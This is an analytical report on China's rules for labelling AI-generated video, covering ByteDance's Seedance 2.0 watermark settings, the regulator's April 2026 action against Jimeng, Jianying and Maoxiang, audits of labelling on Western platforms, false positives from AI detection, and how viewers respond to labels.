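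Testers can avoid this difficulty by posting AI content themselves, since they then know what it is. Indicator, a publication about online deception, did this with hundreds of synthetic pictures and clips on five platforms outside China, among them YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and found that the platforms mostly failed to label them properly. Without a similar test in China, it is impossible to say whether the Chinese rules produce better results.

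A Chinese version of the test could compare clips that still have their AIGC field with clips that have lost it, and clips from Jimeng with clips from foreign generators. It would measure how well platforms catch undeclared content, though not how often ordinary users fail to declare it. Independent testers would break Article 10 of the Labelling Measures by posting AI videos without declaring them. The CAC could authorise the test or run it itself, and its March plan for short videos already provided for inspections and evidence collection.

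## Whether ByteDance's services complied

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three of ByteDance's Chinese services, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. So ByteDance did not fully comply with the labelling rules. It is less clear whether watermark-free Seedance 2.0 videos were part of the problem. That depends on what each service put in its files, and reports of the CAC's notice neither name the model nor specify which labels were missing.

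### Where the "watermark-free" claim came from

One news site reported that ByteDance had called Seedance 2.0's output "completely watermark-free". ByteDance's official launch post does not contain that phrase or mention watermarks or labels. The post's only condition for users is that portraits of real people require identity verification or prior legal authorisation.

In the same post, though, ByteDance describes some of the model's close-ups as "indistinguishable from actual real-world shooting". That description would make it hard for ByteDance to argue that such clips needed no visible label because they would not confuse anyone.

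According to Zilan Qian's OCPL analysis, Jimeng offers subscribers unmarked versions of videos, and the claim may have come from these. "Unmarked" could mean that a video lacks a logo, an "AI生成" notice, or both. The claim may instead have come from a setting that ByteDance offers software developers, where the meaning of "watermark" is easier to establish.

### The watermark setting for developers

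Companies that build on Seedance can request clips from ByteDance's servers through a programming interface, without using Jimeng. Each request names the model, describes the scene and chooses settings such as length and aspect ratio. One setting, "watermark", can be true or false.

The documentation for ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine (Volcengine), includes a sample request with the watermark set to false. The request is for an older model, Seedance 1.0 Pro, and goes to a server address in the Beijing region. The sample's task number begins with 20251125, which looks like the date 25 November 2025. If so, ByteDance was showing customers of its Beijing servers how to request video without a watermark almost three months after labels became compulsory.

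A sample doesn't show what happens when a customer leaves the setting out. Cloudflare, an American internet company that passes its customers' orders on to ByteDance, gives the default as false in its documentation page *Seedance 2.0*. The reseller APIYI lists the same default for the model in its Chinese documentation. Resellers can choose their own defaults, so ByteDance's may be different.

APIYI also says that the setting controls whether the video gets an "AI 生成" watermark. *C# 使用豆包 AI 模型实现首尾帧模式的视频生成*, a developer's article about an earlier Doubao video model, describes the equivalent setting in the same way. Both descriptions come from outside ByteDance. The Labelling Standard accepts "AI 生成" as the wording of a visible label.

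For developers, at least, the watermark appears to be the AI notice itself, so a clip generated with the watermark setting off would have no visible label in the picture. This undermines the most innocent explanation of "watermark-free", that only a logo was missing.

Supplying an unlabelled file could still be lawful under Article 9 if the developer had accepted the terms and asked for one. Typing "false" arguably counts as asking, while leaving the setting out does not. The answer is less clear for developers who copied Volcengine's sample code without reading every line, as developers often do, because they would have made the request without noticing.

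Volcengine automatically deletes the task number after seven days. This would breach Article 9's six-month rule if the number were the only record of the recipient, which seems unlikely because a cloud company needs customer records for billing. Compliance therefore depends on whether ByteDance can still link each clip to a customer after the task number is deleted.

None of these documents explains whether the watermark setting affects the embedded label. The setting adds words to the picture, so it would be natural for it to leave the metadata unchanged, but its documentation doesn't mention the AIGC field.

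### The safeguards announced for other countries

When ByteDance prepared to sell Seedance 2.0 abroad, it disclosed much more about how it would mark the videos. Table.Media's *AI model* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company planned to improve the model's watermarking before the global launch. Two days later, The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that all the model's output in CapCut would have a visible watermark, C2PA data and an invisible watermark that ByteDance designed to identify a video even after people had shared or altered it elsewhere.

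C2PA is an international standard for recording where a file came from. The generator adds a statement to the file about how the file was made, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the result with a cryptographic key. Software can then check whether anyone has changed the statement or moved it to a different video. The Chinese AIGC field holds similar information but doesn't need a signature.

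However, C2PA data is usually stored as metadata too, so an editing program that removes one label will probably remove the other. The invisible watermark is meant for this case, but it helps other companies only if ByteDance gives them a way to detect it.

Pressure for these safeguards came mainly from Hollywood. In February, a Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop spread widely, and six major studios sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. CapCut added the marks and also blocked users from making videos from pictures or clips of real faces, or generating copyrighted characters without permission. Doubao and Jimeng, by contrast, had let people in China use their own faces after an identity check. The Next Web also saw the marks as preparation for the European Union's transparency rules for AI content, then due to take effect in August.

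ByteDance first released Seedance 2.0 abroad to paying CapCut users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. If The Next Web is right that all output had a visible watermark, these users could not pay to avoid it, unlike Jimeng subscribers in China.

Other reports do not mention a visible mark. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists only an invisible watermark among the model's features, and Qian writes that ByteDance's overseas service delivers unmarked output by default. The reports may describe the service at different times. The Next Web published its report while the United States was still excluded from the release, and the DeepLearning.AI article covers a later, wider release, so ByteDance could have dropped the visible mark in between.

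They may also describe different products. DeepLearning.AI lists CapCut, the Dreamina website, two ByteDance cloud services (BytePlus and Volcengine) and outside companies such as Higgsfield.ai as places to get the model. A promise about CapCut doesn't necessarily cover the others. Someone who looked only at the picture could also call a video "unmarked" even though it had an invisible watermark.

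The announcement shows that ByteDance had a digital watermark for Seedance 2.0 within about seven weeks of the launch. If ByteDance's Chinese videos lacked one, technical difficulty would therefore not explain why.

### What the files carried

The table shows what is known about each service. "Unknown" means that none of the reports or documents described here establishes whether the service added the mark, and it may well have done so.

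| Service | Brand watermark | Visible label | Embedded label | Digital watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimeng, free, 2026 | OCPL reports a watermark but its type is unclear | May be the same mark | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jimeng, paid, 2026 | Apparently none | Apparently none | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jianying, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Doubao, from February 2026 | Unknown for video | Unknown for video | Unknown for video | Unknown |
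| Volcengine's programming interface | Unknown | "AI生成" if the customer switches it on; APIYI gives the default as off | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cloudflare's version of the interface | Watermark of unstated type, off by default | May be the same mark | Unknown | Unknown |
| CapCut abroad, from late March 2026 | Unknown | Announced, but not in all reports | C2PA data announced; AIGC field unknown | Announced |

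Doubao's row is empty because the evidence doesn't show what the service attached to a Seedance 2.0 clip. Xinhua's figure is a total of labelled items, and the "magic tool" is for Doubao pictures.

The gaps in the embedded-label column matter most, because Article 9 does not permit a missing AIGC field. A tester could check for the field in an afternoon by making one clip in each of free Jimeng, paid Jimeng and Doubao, generating a fourth through Volcengine with the watermark off, and reading the metadata of all four files.

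The digital watermark is harder to test from outside, because a tester who finds nothing may simply not have ByteDance's detector.

### What the CAC found in April

The CAC's inspectors presumably looked at the files, since Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that recent inspections found the problems. GMT8 Press's English translation of the notice, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), describes the finding as a failure to "effectively implement" the labelling requirements. This could mean that labels were absent, too small, too brief, or missing from some downloads. It could also mean that only the embedded labels were at fault.

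The inspectors seem more likely to have found fault with how particular services applied labels than with Seedance 2.0 itself. Their complaint covers Maoxiang, an AI character app, so it is unlikely to be only about the model. (*China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, a Reuters report (Chen and Cash, 2026), calls Maoxiang a video editor, which makes the three services look more alike than they are.) Doubao also offered Seedance 2.0, and would probably be on the list if the model had been the problem wherever it appeared, but it isn't.

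The CAC also identified Jimeng as a website, but Jianying and Maoxiang as apps. Inspectors may have looked at Jimeng's website because websites don't go through the labelling check that app stores must make. Or the CAC may just classify the service as a website.

The notice gives no date for the inspections beyond "recently". The notice was issued 75 days after the launch of Seedance 2.0, and ByteDance could have changed its labels several times in between. The finding therefore does not prove that Jimeng was breaking the rules on 12 February, when ChinaTalk's puzzle arose, though nothing suggests that its labels were better then.

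At the CAC's direction, local internet regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. TechNode writes that the authorities had told local regulators to act swiftly, which could suggest that the penalties were still to come, but Jiang and Xinhua both describe them as already imposed. According to TechNode, a CAC official said there was no room for compromise or circumvention.

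Acting against a generator is an efficient way to enforce labelling. Xinhua reports that people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. A platform that adds a missing notice fixes only one post, but if Jimeng corrects its download button, every later clip will have a label when it is downloaded.

### The penalties the law allows

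In the wording GMT8 Press gives, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures for generative AI services and the Labelling Measures, but gave no article numbers. Without them, it is hard to tell how much more severely it could have punished ByteDance.

The Labelling Measures refer to other rules for penalties. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to label generated pictures and video in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the authorities apply any penalty set by a national law or administrative regulation. If there is none, Article 21 does not provide for a fine, but the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

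The Cybersecurity Law does allow fines, and amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised them. In the worst cases, such as when a company's failure to stop prohibited information has especially serious consequences, the authorities can now fine the company up to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) and a responsible employee up to 1 million yuan. They can also close a website or app. But the law does not mention labels on AI content, so to fine ByteDance under it, the regulator would have to treat a missing label as a breach of one of the law's broader duties.

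The steps reported in April are near the bottom of this scale. A summons requires a company to meet with officials, and a correction order requires it to fix the problem. A warning is the mildest formal administrative penalty. None of the reports mentions a fine on ByteDance, a suspension or a removal from app stores.

Chen and Cash note that the CAC gave no details of the penalties on staff. The authorities may have fined individual managers, or ByteDance may have disciplined them at the regulator's insistence. Personal penalties may well worry managers more than a corporate warning does, but only if the penalties have consequences for them.

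ByteDance fared better than some other companies. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the authorities summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps over labelling, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down. ByteDance's size might explain the difference, or the other operators may have missed their deadlines or done something worse.

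Being named publicly was also a punishment. The CAC used asterisks to partly hide the names of offending apps in the sample cases of its September notice, but it named Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng in full, and foreign news agencies reported the story the same day.

### How the action bears on ChinaTalk's question

ChinaTalk was at least partly right about the facts. Nearly eight months after the rules took effect, ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, was still not labelling properly in three of its services. Weak detection can't excuse this, because Jimeng doesn't need detection to identify videos it generated itself.

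The action fits less well with ChinaTalk's explanation that the authorities tolerate unlabelled video to help a growing industry. Officials who wanted to protect ByteDance could have raised the matter privately, but they criticised the company in public within three months of its most celebrated launch. However, a government could promote both labelling and the industry by publicly criticising a favoured company while leaving its business alone. Fines were never likely to be the deterrent, because even the highest one in the Cybersecurity Law would be less than 1% of what Kuaishou earned in 2025 from Kling, its rival to Seedance.

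The rules may still permit such downloads, although ByteDance could not justify everything its services did by pointing to Article 9. The CAC may have objected to labels in Maoxiang's chats or metadata in Jianying's exports, but not to Jimeng's paid downloads. Qian's analysis gives this reading some weak support. She was still collecting examples in early June, more than a month after the notice, and she describes the unmarked versions for Jimeng subscribers as a current offer. If she checked the offer after April, it was still available after the order to correct Jimeng's labelling, which would be odd if the CAC had objected to it. But she may have checked it earlier.

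Some companies had already lost their apps in the CAC's November 2025 action, which undermines the idea that enforcement moved in stages from individual users in February to companies in April. The November action is also hard to reconcile with Li's description of February as the first major enforcement action since labels became compulsory. A simpler explanation is that the CAC inspects different targets in turn and publishes what it finds. MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) presents the April action as part of a general tightening, which fits either explanation.

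The CAC did not need a plan for enforcement to be working. What matters more is whether the three services changed.

### What changed after April

Neither the CAC nor ByteDance appears to have published an account of the corrections. In its September notice, the CAC praised Doubao's labelling but did not mention Jimeng, Jianying or Maoxiang. The notice gives only partial names for the four apps in its sample cases, but none of them could be one of these three. The CAC also said that the authorities had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps during the campaign, and that those that refused to correct their faults faced warnings, fines, removal or closure.

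The lack of a second published finding is mildly encouraging for ByteDance, since the regulator could easily have used a repeat of the same problem as an example. But the regulator may not have checked again. The campaign was mainly about harmful content, so its inspectors may have paid little attention to the files users download from a generator.

Cloudflare's documentation for the newer Seedance 2.5 still includes a watermark setting, so developers outside China could still choose whether to add one. This is weak evidence about Jimeng, which might add a label to every Seedance 2.5 clip before the user can download it.

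## Whether labels survive re-uploading and inform viewers

Even if Jimeng corrected every label after April, viewers would benefit only if the information lasted until they saw the video. All three groups that have explained the February puzzle assume that it can. Critics of weak enforcement expect stricter enforcement to put notices on screens, defenders of Article 9 rely on users and platforms to add a label later, and the CAC counts labels as progress. Most measurements that test this assumption come from Western platforms, which the Chinese rules do not cover.

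### From download to upload

If the user in Shanghai lawfully obtains the flooded metro clip without a visible label, the downloaded file should still have its AIGC field and may also have a digital watermark.

The user then trims the clip, adds a caption and joins it to phone footage of the same station. The AIGC field is no longer fully accurate, since half of the new video is real, and the editing program may drop the field on export. A digital watermark is more likely to survive, although heavy editing can weaken it.

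Weibo may then have to rely only on the user's declaration, if there is one, and any traces of AI generation in the picture. Any notice Weibo adds appears beside the video, so it is lost when someone saves the video and posts it on Bilibili. Only the metadata that Weibo must write into the file could remain with the video.

The chance that viewers on Weibo get a notice depends on three things. Let *m* be the chance that the AIGC field survives, *d* the chance that the user declares the clip if it doesn't, and *t* the chance that Weibo spots the clip if both fail. If Weibo always acts on what it finds, the chance of a notice is

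m + (1 − m)d + (1 − m)(1 − d)t.

For an ordinary user, *m* might be 50%, *d* 60% and *t* 40%, which gives a chance of 88%. Someone who wants to deceive people will not declare the clip and will probably try to remove the metadata. With *m* at 10%, *d* at zero and *t* unchanged, the chance falls to 46%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two users comes from the system's design, which works best on people who don't intend to mislead anyone.

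The value of *t* also varies between platforms. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, told Xinhua in February that platforms apply different standards and differ in how well they detect AI content, so a video that needs a label on one platform may go unchecked on another.

### What happened to known AI uploads

Indicator first tested labelling end to end in October 2025, using 516 AI posts on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

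In 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a post got a label depended partly on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it.

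*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of generators in September. The researchers asked ten AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street, which gave them 17 files. They checked each file for machine-readable signals, posted it from an empty account and looked for a label after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube, which took only the videos, 5 of 8. Together, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

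Missing signals explain little of the shortfall in labelling. Only two files, both from the generator Luma, had no machine-readable signal. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

Some of the results bear directly on Chinese labels:

| Tool | Signals found in its files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | C2PA data and SynthID; visible watermark on the video | 7 of 7 |
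| CapCut (ByteDance) | C2PA data and a visible watermark | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA data; SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | AIGC field and a visible watermark | 3 of 4 |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | AIGC field and a visible watermark | 1 of 7 |

The CapCut video was made with Seedance 1.0 Fast, an earlier model in the same series as Seedance 2.0. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube labelled it, but X did not. So at least one Seedance clip kept enough information for three platforms, each run by a different company, to label it.

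Kling's files had the AIGC field that Chinese law requires, set to the value for confirmed AI content, yet only TikTok labelled the video and no platform labelled the image. HappyHorse's video had the same field but was labelled much more often. Either Western platforms read the field inconsistently, or something else led them to label HappyHorse's video. With only 11 uploads between the two tools, it is hard to tell which.

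Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and checked the files again. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read, such as SynthID. This is decent evidence for the engineers' view that a watermark in the picture outlasts metadata, though each file had been through only one platform's ordinary processing, and nobody had edited it or tried to damage the mark. The test gives no information about ByteDance's own invisible watermark, because the auditors' tools could not have detected it.

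A platform can read a file's metadata before discarding it, so it can still label the first post. But if someone saves the video and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform may have no metadata to read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that users downloaded. The Labelling Measures require much the same from Weibo and Douyin, so Chinese labels should be more durable than those on Instagram or X if the platforms comply.

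Untouched files are also the easy case. To see how labels work on real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts from the same four platforms. They found 400 of these by searching for words such as "war", "explosion" and "police", and identified 43 deepfakes among them, meaning realistic content that people could mistake for the truth. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform's label. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the rate is well below that for the untouched uploads. The deepfakes in the full sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views.

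The true rate could be even lower, because the annotators counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs. In five cases, the platform had labelled a post in which the annotators found no clear evidence of AI, even after a long look.

### Clips from foreign generators

Chinese platforms can't rely on the AIGC metadata field to identify videos from Sora or Google's Veo, because foreign companies have no duty to add it. ChinaTalk reports that these clips are popular on Chinese social media and are usually the funniest, since many Chinese models tend to avoid anything subversive.

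These clips may still carry a record of their origin. In the September audit, the Sora and Gemini videos both had C2PA data, and the Gemini video also had SynthID and a visible mark. If Weibo read C2PA data, it could recognise both files as AI-generated, as long as nobody had edited them first. The Measures don't mention foreign formats, so Weibo would probably have to treat the data as a trace of AI generation and word its notice as a suspicion, even though a signed statement from OpenAI is better evidence than an AIGC field that anyone can rewrite.

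The same problem occurs in reverse when someone posts a Kling clip on X. The clip leaves China carrying a label required there, but X may not recognise it.

In *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026), Li Wenlong, a law professor at Zhejiang University, distinguishes four ways to establish that content is AI-generated: looking for telltale patterns, searching a record of what generators have produced, reading metadata and reading digital watermarks. Li observes that regulators tend to combine metadata and watermarks. All the methods except pattern detection require cooperation from the generator's provider. Pattern detection is therefore the only one that works without cooperation from abroad, but it is also the most likely to misidentify a real video as AI-generated.

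### Real footage with AI-made parts

A label that reaches the viewer may still contain too little information. The Xiaohongshu clips that ChinaTalk described showed a real hill with artificial clouds. If the platform labels such a video "contains AI-generated content", the label is correct, but someone who wants to visit the hill doesn't know whether it exists.

A December 2026 dispute over photographs raised the same difficulty. *谢娜摄影师多个作品被平台标注含AI* (中国蓝新闻, 2026) reports that pictures of the television host Xie Na caused an argument online because they involved AI. Her photographer had told users that he used AI in post-production, and reporters found that the platform had marked several of his other pictures as containing AI content. He apologised and withdrew the disputed pictures because they closely resembled another photographer's work. The AI notices were apparently accurate, but they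 could not show how much of a picture came from a camera, or that part of it resembled someone else's.

European guidelines from July 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise them, treat cropping, colour adjustment and compression as standard edits, and inserting, removing or replacing objects, or altering a face, as manipulation. The artificial clouds would probably count as manipulation. But when the auditors applied these guidelines to real posts, they found the boundary highly subjective for partly AI-made videos, even with a detailed codebook, and an uploader choosing a label in a few seconds will not do better.

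### What platforms ask users to declare

Chinese platforms have asked users to declare AI content since the rules took effect. In September 2025 WeChat told users that they had to label their own AI content and must not remove or hide existing labels, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*. Since May 2026 uploaders of short videos have had to choose a label before publishing. The AI option reads "含有AI生成内容" ("contains AI-generated content") and does not distinguish partly generated videos from wholly generated ones.

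Douyin went further in December 2026 with revised rules for people who promote local businesses such as restaurants, hotels and hairdressers. *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范*, a *Yangtse Evening Post* article from 4 December, reports that creators who use AI must add the notice "内容由AI生成" ("content generated by AI"). Under the rules, videos that sell vouchers for local services should in principle use real footage of the goods, the setting and the results of the service. Creators may use AI to improve the picture, add light or smooth a transition, as long as they keep the real subject.

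Creators still may not generate a queue outside a restaurant that has none, or exaggerate the size of a dish. They also may not show a virtual person visiting the restaurant and recommending it, because that person has never eaten there. Douyin may warn creators, reduce a video's reach, hide it from everyone but the creator, deduct credit points, or restrict what creators can publish and promote, depending on how serious the breach is.

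These rules deal with partly AI-made footage better than a label can, because they specify which parts must be real. A customer deciding where to eat needs to know that the dish and the queue are real, and a notice that something in the video is artificial doesn't tell them that. But the rules cover only one kind of content, and Douyin still has to find the violations, since a creator who invents a queue has an obvious reason not to declare it. The duty to label also applies to AI use in general, so a restaurant that used AI to brighten its dining room could get the same notice as one that used it to invent its menu, at least until Douyin removed the second video.

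### When a platform doubts real footage

On 11 October 2026 a man posted a video of himself doing pull-ups on an ancient beam at the Hanging Temple, a monastery built into a cliff in Shanxi province. The platform added the notice "可能含AI生成内容" ("may contain AI-generated content"), and several news outlets repeated the notice in their headlines. Two days later the temple's managers confirmed from surveillance footage that the pull-ups were real and had taken place on 27 September. The police opened a case.

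In *悬空寺事件被标注“可能含AI”，暴露算法盲区* (2026), a *Yangtse Evening Post* commentary, Kong Xiaoping writes that people first condemned the man for damaging a relic, then noticed the label and wondered whether he had faked the video for attention. The video showed a real offence, but for two days it looked like a possible hoax. Kong suspects that the software flagged the video because the scene was so odd. If so, false alarms will be most common for strange events, which are also the ones people most want to verify.

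Kong also explains that "may contain" indicates the platform's own judgement, while an uploader's declaration appears as "author's statement: contains AI-generated content". The Measures instead use "may" for declared content and "suspected" for content the platform has detected. A viewer who had read the Measures would therefore have mistaken the platform's judgement in the Hanging Temple notice for the man's own declaration.

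Even a fairly accurate detector produces many such errors, because most videos are real. Suppose a platform receives a million videos with no AIGC field and no declaration, and 50,000 of them are AI-generated. If its detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones, it marks

0.80 × 50,000 = 40,000 AI-generated videos and

0.02 × 950,000 = 19,000 real ones.

Almost a third of the notices would then be wrong. The platform could set the detector to flag fewer real videos, but it would then miss more fakes. According to Xinhua, the CAC said in September that Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and others had strengthened their detection systems and expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. It gave no error rates. Such databases should help more with fakes that use a celebrity's face than with new fakes of events such as a flooded station.

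A mistaken finding can also lead to a penalty. In a case the Beijing Internet Court published in November 2026, a platform decided that a user named Tang had posted AI-generated text without a label, hid the post and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang said a person had written the text, appealed without success and sued. The platform replied that software and human reviewers had both identified the text as AI-generated, and that it did not have to explain how because the method was a technical secret.

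The court ruled for Tang. According to its case summary, *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), a platform may check for AI content and act on what it finds, but it needs a reasonable basis for the result. The court considered it unrealistic to demand drafts as proof because Tang had written the text spontaneously. The platform controlled the software and its results, so it had to give some explanation. The court ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. In *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*, China National Radio (2026) quotes Zhao Changxin, one of the court's vice-presidents, as saying more generally that a platform that imposes a penalty has to show that it was lawful and reasonable.

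The ruling may help people who film real events somewhat less. Someone accused of generating a video can often produce the original recording from a phone, so a court might think it fair to ask for it. It is also unclear whether a platform owes an explanation when it adds a notice without punishing anyone, as happened at the Hanging Temple. A platform that fears lawsuits could mark more videos as doubtful and penalise fewer uploaders, which would protect uploaders from bans but leave viewers with more false notices.

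Elsewhere, people whose real work gets an AI label often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube has since tried a compromise in which creators can remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This would have helped with a real video like the one from the Hanging Temple, but it would also let dishonest creators remove correct labels just as easily.

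### What viewers do with a label

Viewers first have to notice the label. In the audit of Western platforms, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, where people have to tap to find them. Chinese law requires a more prominent notice, but CCTV News describes the labels on short videos as small white text and asks its audience whether they have ever noticed it. Similar lines also identify marketing, reposts, fiction and personal opinions, and Kuaishou and Weibo have added warnings about dangerous or disturbing content. People who see small text under most videos may stop reading it.

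A research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that Chinese users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. Xinhua's article does not explain how the team measured this or separated the effect of labels from that of five months of news about better fakes.

Viewers can also become more sceptical without getting better at telling real videos from fake ones. Suppose they used to believe 80% of real videos and 50% of fake ones, and now believe 60% and 30%. They are fooled by fewer fakes but wrongly doubt more real videos, and because the gap is still 30 percentage points, they are no better at telling the two apart.

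Experiments on labels have had mixed results. Several studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation. Others found that labelling an AI illustration can make people doubt the true claim it accompanies, or that labels can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content without one. The review also cites a 2026 paper by Clark and Lewandowsky, in which deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings. So a viewer could read the notice on the metro clip, accept that it is fake, and still feel uneasy about taking the metro.

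The most awkward effect for China is that labelling can make unlabelled AI videos more convincing. As platforms label ordinary AI videos more reliably, viewers have more reason to assume that a video without a label is real, so anyone who evades labelling gains more. If Wang Hao, the guesthouse owner with the AI-generated Maybach, had posted his video under the new rules without declaring it, and the platform had missed it, his friends might have believed it more readily than before.

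Labels could also affect what people share. Some of the studies in the review found less engagement with content labelled as AI-generated, which would give creators a reason not to declare it. But *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. In the audit, 58% of the AI content had no label in the first round of data collection, and 41% had none in the second. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because creators who label their videos may also make different kinds of video.

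The review does not report results separately for Chinese viewers, who have seen compulsory labels since 2025 and may react differently. In January 2026, researchers at Hunan University registered an experiment titled *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags on Knowledge Dissemination*. It should be closer to the Chinese case, though it concerns how knowledge spreads rather than how viewers decide whether a station has flooded.

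To find out whether the system informs viewers, researchers would have to combine the upload test that the CAC could authorise with an experiment. They would post AI clips with and without their AIGC field, along with real and partly AI-made videos, on Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and record which videos got a notice. They would then show the videos to two random groups of Chinese users. One group would see the notices as the platforms had displayed them, and the other would see no notices. The researchers would ask both groups what had really happened and what they would share.

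Suppose the group without notices believes 80% of the real videos and 50% of the AI-generated ones, a gap of 30 points. In the other group, 60% of the AI videos have a notice. Viewers believe 25% of those, but they believe 55% of the AI videos without one, because the missing notice reassures them. Their average belief in AI videos is

0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 55% = 37%.

If false alarms also reduce belief in the real videos from 80% to 78%, the gap is 41 points. The notices would then have improved viewers' judgement by 11 points, after subtracting the harm from missed fakes and from real videos wrongly marked. For partly AI-made videos, the researchers would need to ask about the part that matters, such as whether the hill exists. Participants should watch on their own phones at normal speed, and nobody should tell them beforehand that the study is about labels, because people who know that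 will look for the small white text.
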